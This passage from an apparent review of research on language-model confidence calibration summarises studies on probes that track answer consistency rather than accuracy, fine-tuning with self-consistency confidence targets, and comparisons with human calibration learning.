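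The study's main result concerns what the probe had learned to track. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy as the token probability of the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong. For $M$ options with token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to choose one of them. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

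On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the probe tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the same model's probe correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It strongly overestimated accuracy on questions the model reliably got wrong.

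Probes trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the probe's estimate matched consistency. The probes began tracking consistency early in training and accuracy later, and they tracked accuracy only on questions close to the training questions.

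Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to detect how strongly it favors an answer, which works on any subject, and learns from its results which kinds of questions it tends to get right. The first ability doesn't flag wrong answers that the model strongly favors, and the second doesn't help on a new subject. If stated confidence behaves the same way, feedback will lower it for weakly favored answers but leave it near the maximum for many strongly favored errors. The models studied had about 3 to 9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so larger or reasoning models may do better.

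### Examples of doubt

Training also fails if the examples contain too little doubt, as Cacioli (2026) found by accident in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and, for each question, converted the number of right answers into a confidence figure between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by that figure.

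The publicly registered plan left out every question whose most common answer was wrong, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including almost all those with low confidence figures. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a figure of 95%, so the model learned to write 95%. AUROC fell to 0.509, the share of answers at the ceiling rose to 98.4%, and the experiment failed under the plan's rules.

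Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, an unplanned addition, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now stated 5% confidence about as often as 95%, and almost never anything in between, because it had got most of the training questions right either every time or never. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Both confidence levels were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points, but rescaling can fix that now that confidence varies with correctness.

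A third copy, trained on the same answers with the confidence figures shuffled, had an AUROC of 0.501, which is chance level. Training on a mixture of high and low figures was therefore not enough to make the model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. These comparisons come close to testing whether fine-tuning data cause the ceiling, since the model stayed at the ceiling when trained on nearly constant figures and moved off it when trained on matched ones. But the model was already at the ceiling before this training, so the results show that such data can maintain or correct the problem, not how it first arose.

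The successful attempt also lowered accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as far in the first attempt, which left them out. On MMLU, accuracy instead rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, probably because the model changed the form of its answers and Cacioli used different programs to read them. AUROC on MMLU rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

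Despite the title, the method needs questions with known answers, because it counts correct answers rather than matching ones. The paper's AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples depends on the same count, so a user without the answers could not obtain it. The result also comes from one small model and a single training run, chosen after the planned version failed.

### How people and models learn

People learned from fewer examples than models did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made most of their progress after feedback on 200 judgments, while Cacioli used 2,000 questions and Damani and colleagues used 20,000. But the participants received a summary of their calibration, which they could turn into a rule for the next session, whereas the models learned one example at a time from outcomes or from targets based on outcomes. None of these training studies tested whether a model given a summary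 of its own record could adjust as quickly.

In both cases, the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. After training on trivia, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' Llama model was much better calibrated on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after). AUROC rose on both sets of questions, to 0.665 and 0.639, but stayed far below the 0.859 on trivia. By the bell-curve estimate, a program that flags 20% of the right answers would catch about 41% of the errors on the medical questions, compared with 75% on trivia.

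People may also mistake consistency for accuracy. Yax and colleagues cite Caziot and Mamassian, who found in 2021 that people's confidence in what they had seen tracked the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy. The two studies define consistency differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

Trained models' confidence still responds weakly to difficulty. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Confidence therefore changed about a quarter as much as accuracy, which gives a hard–easy coefficient of roughly 0.75. This is close to the 0.72 for people on selected questions, but an estimate from two benchmarks is very rough.

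Adding CalibSFT made confidence follow difficulty more closely. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the unfamiliar ones. Even when the correlation is high, confidence may still fall too little as tasks get harder.
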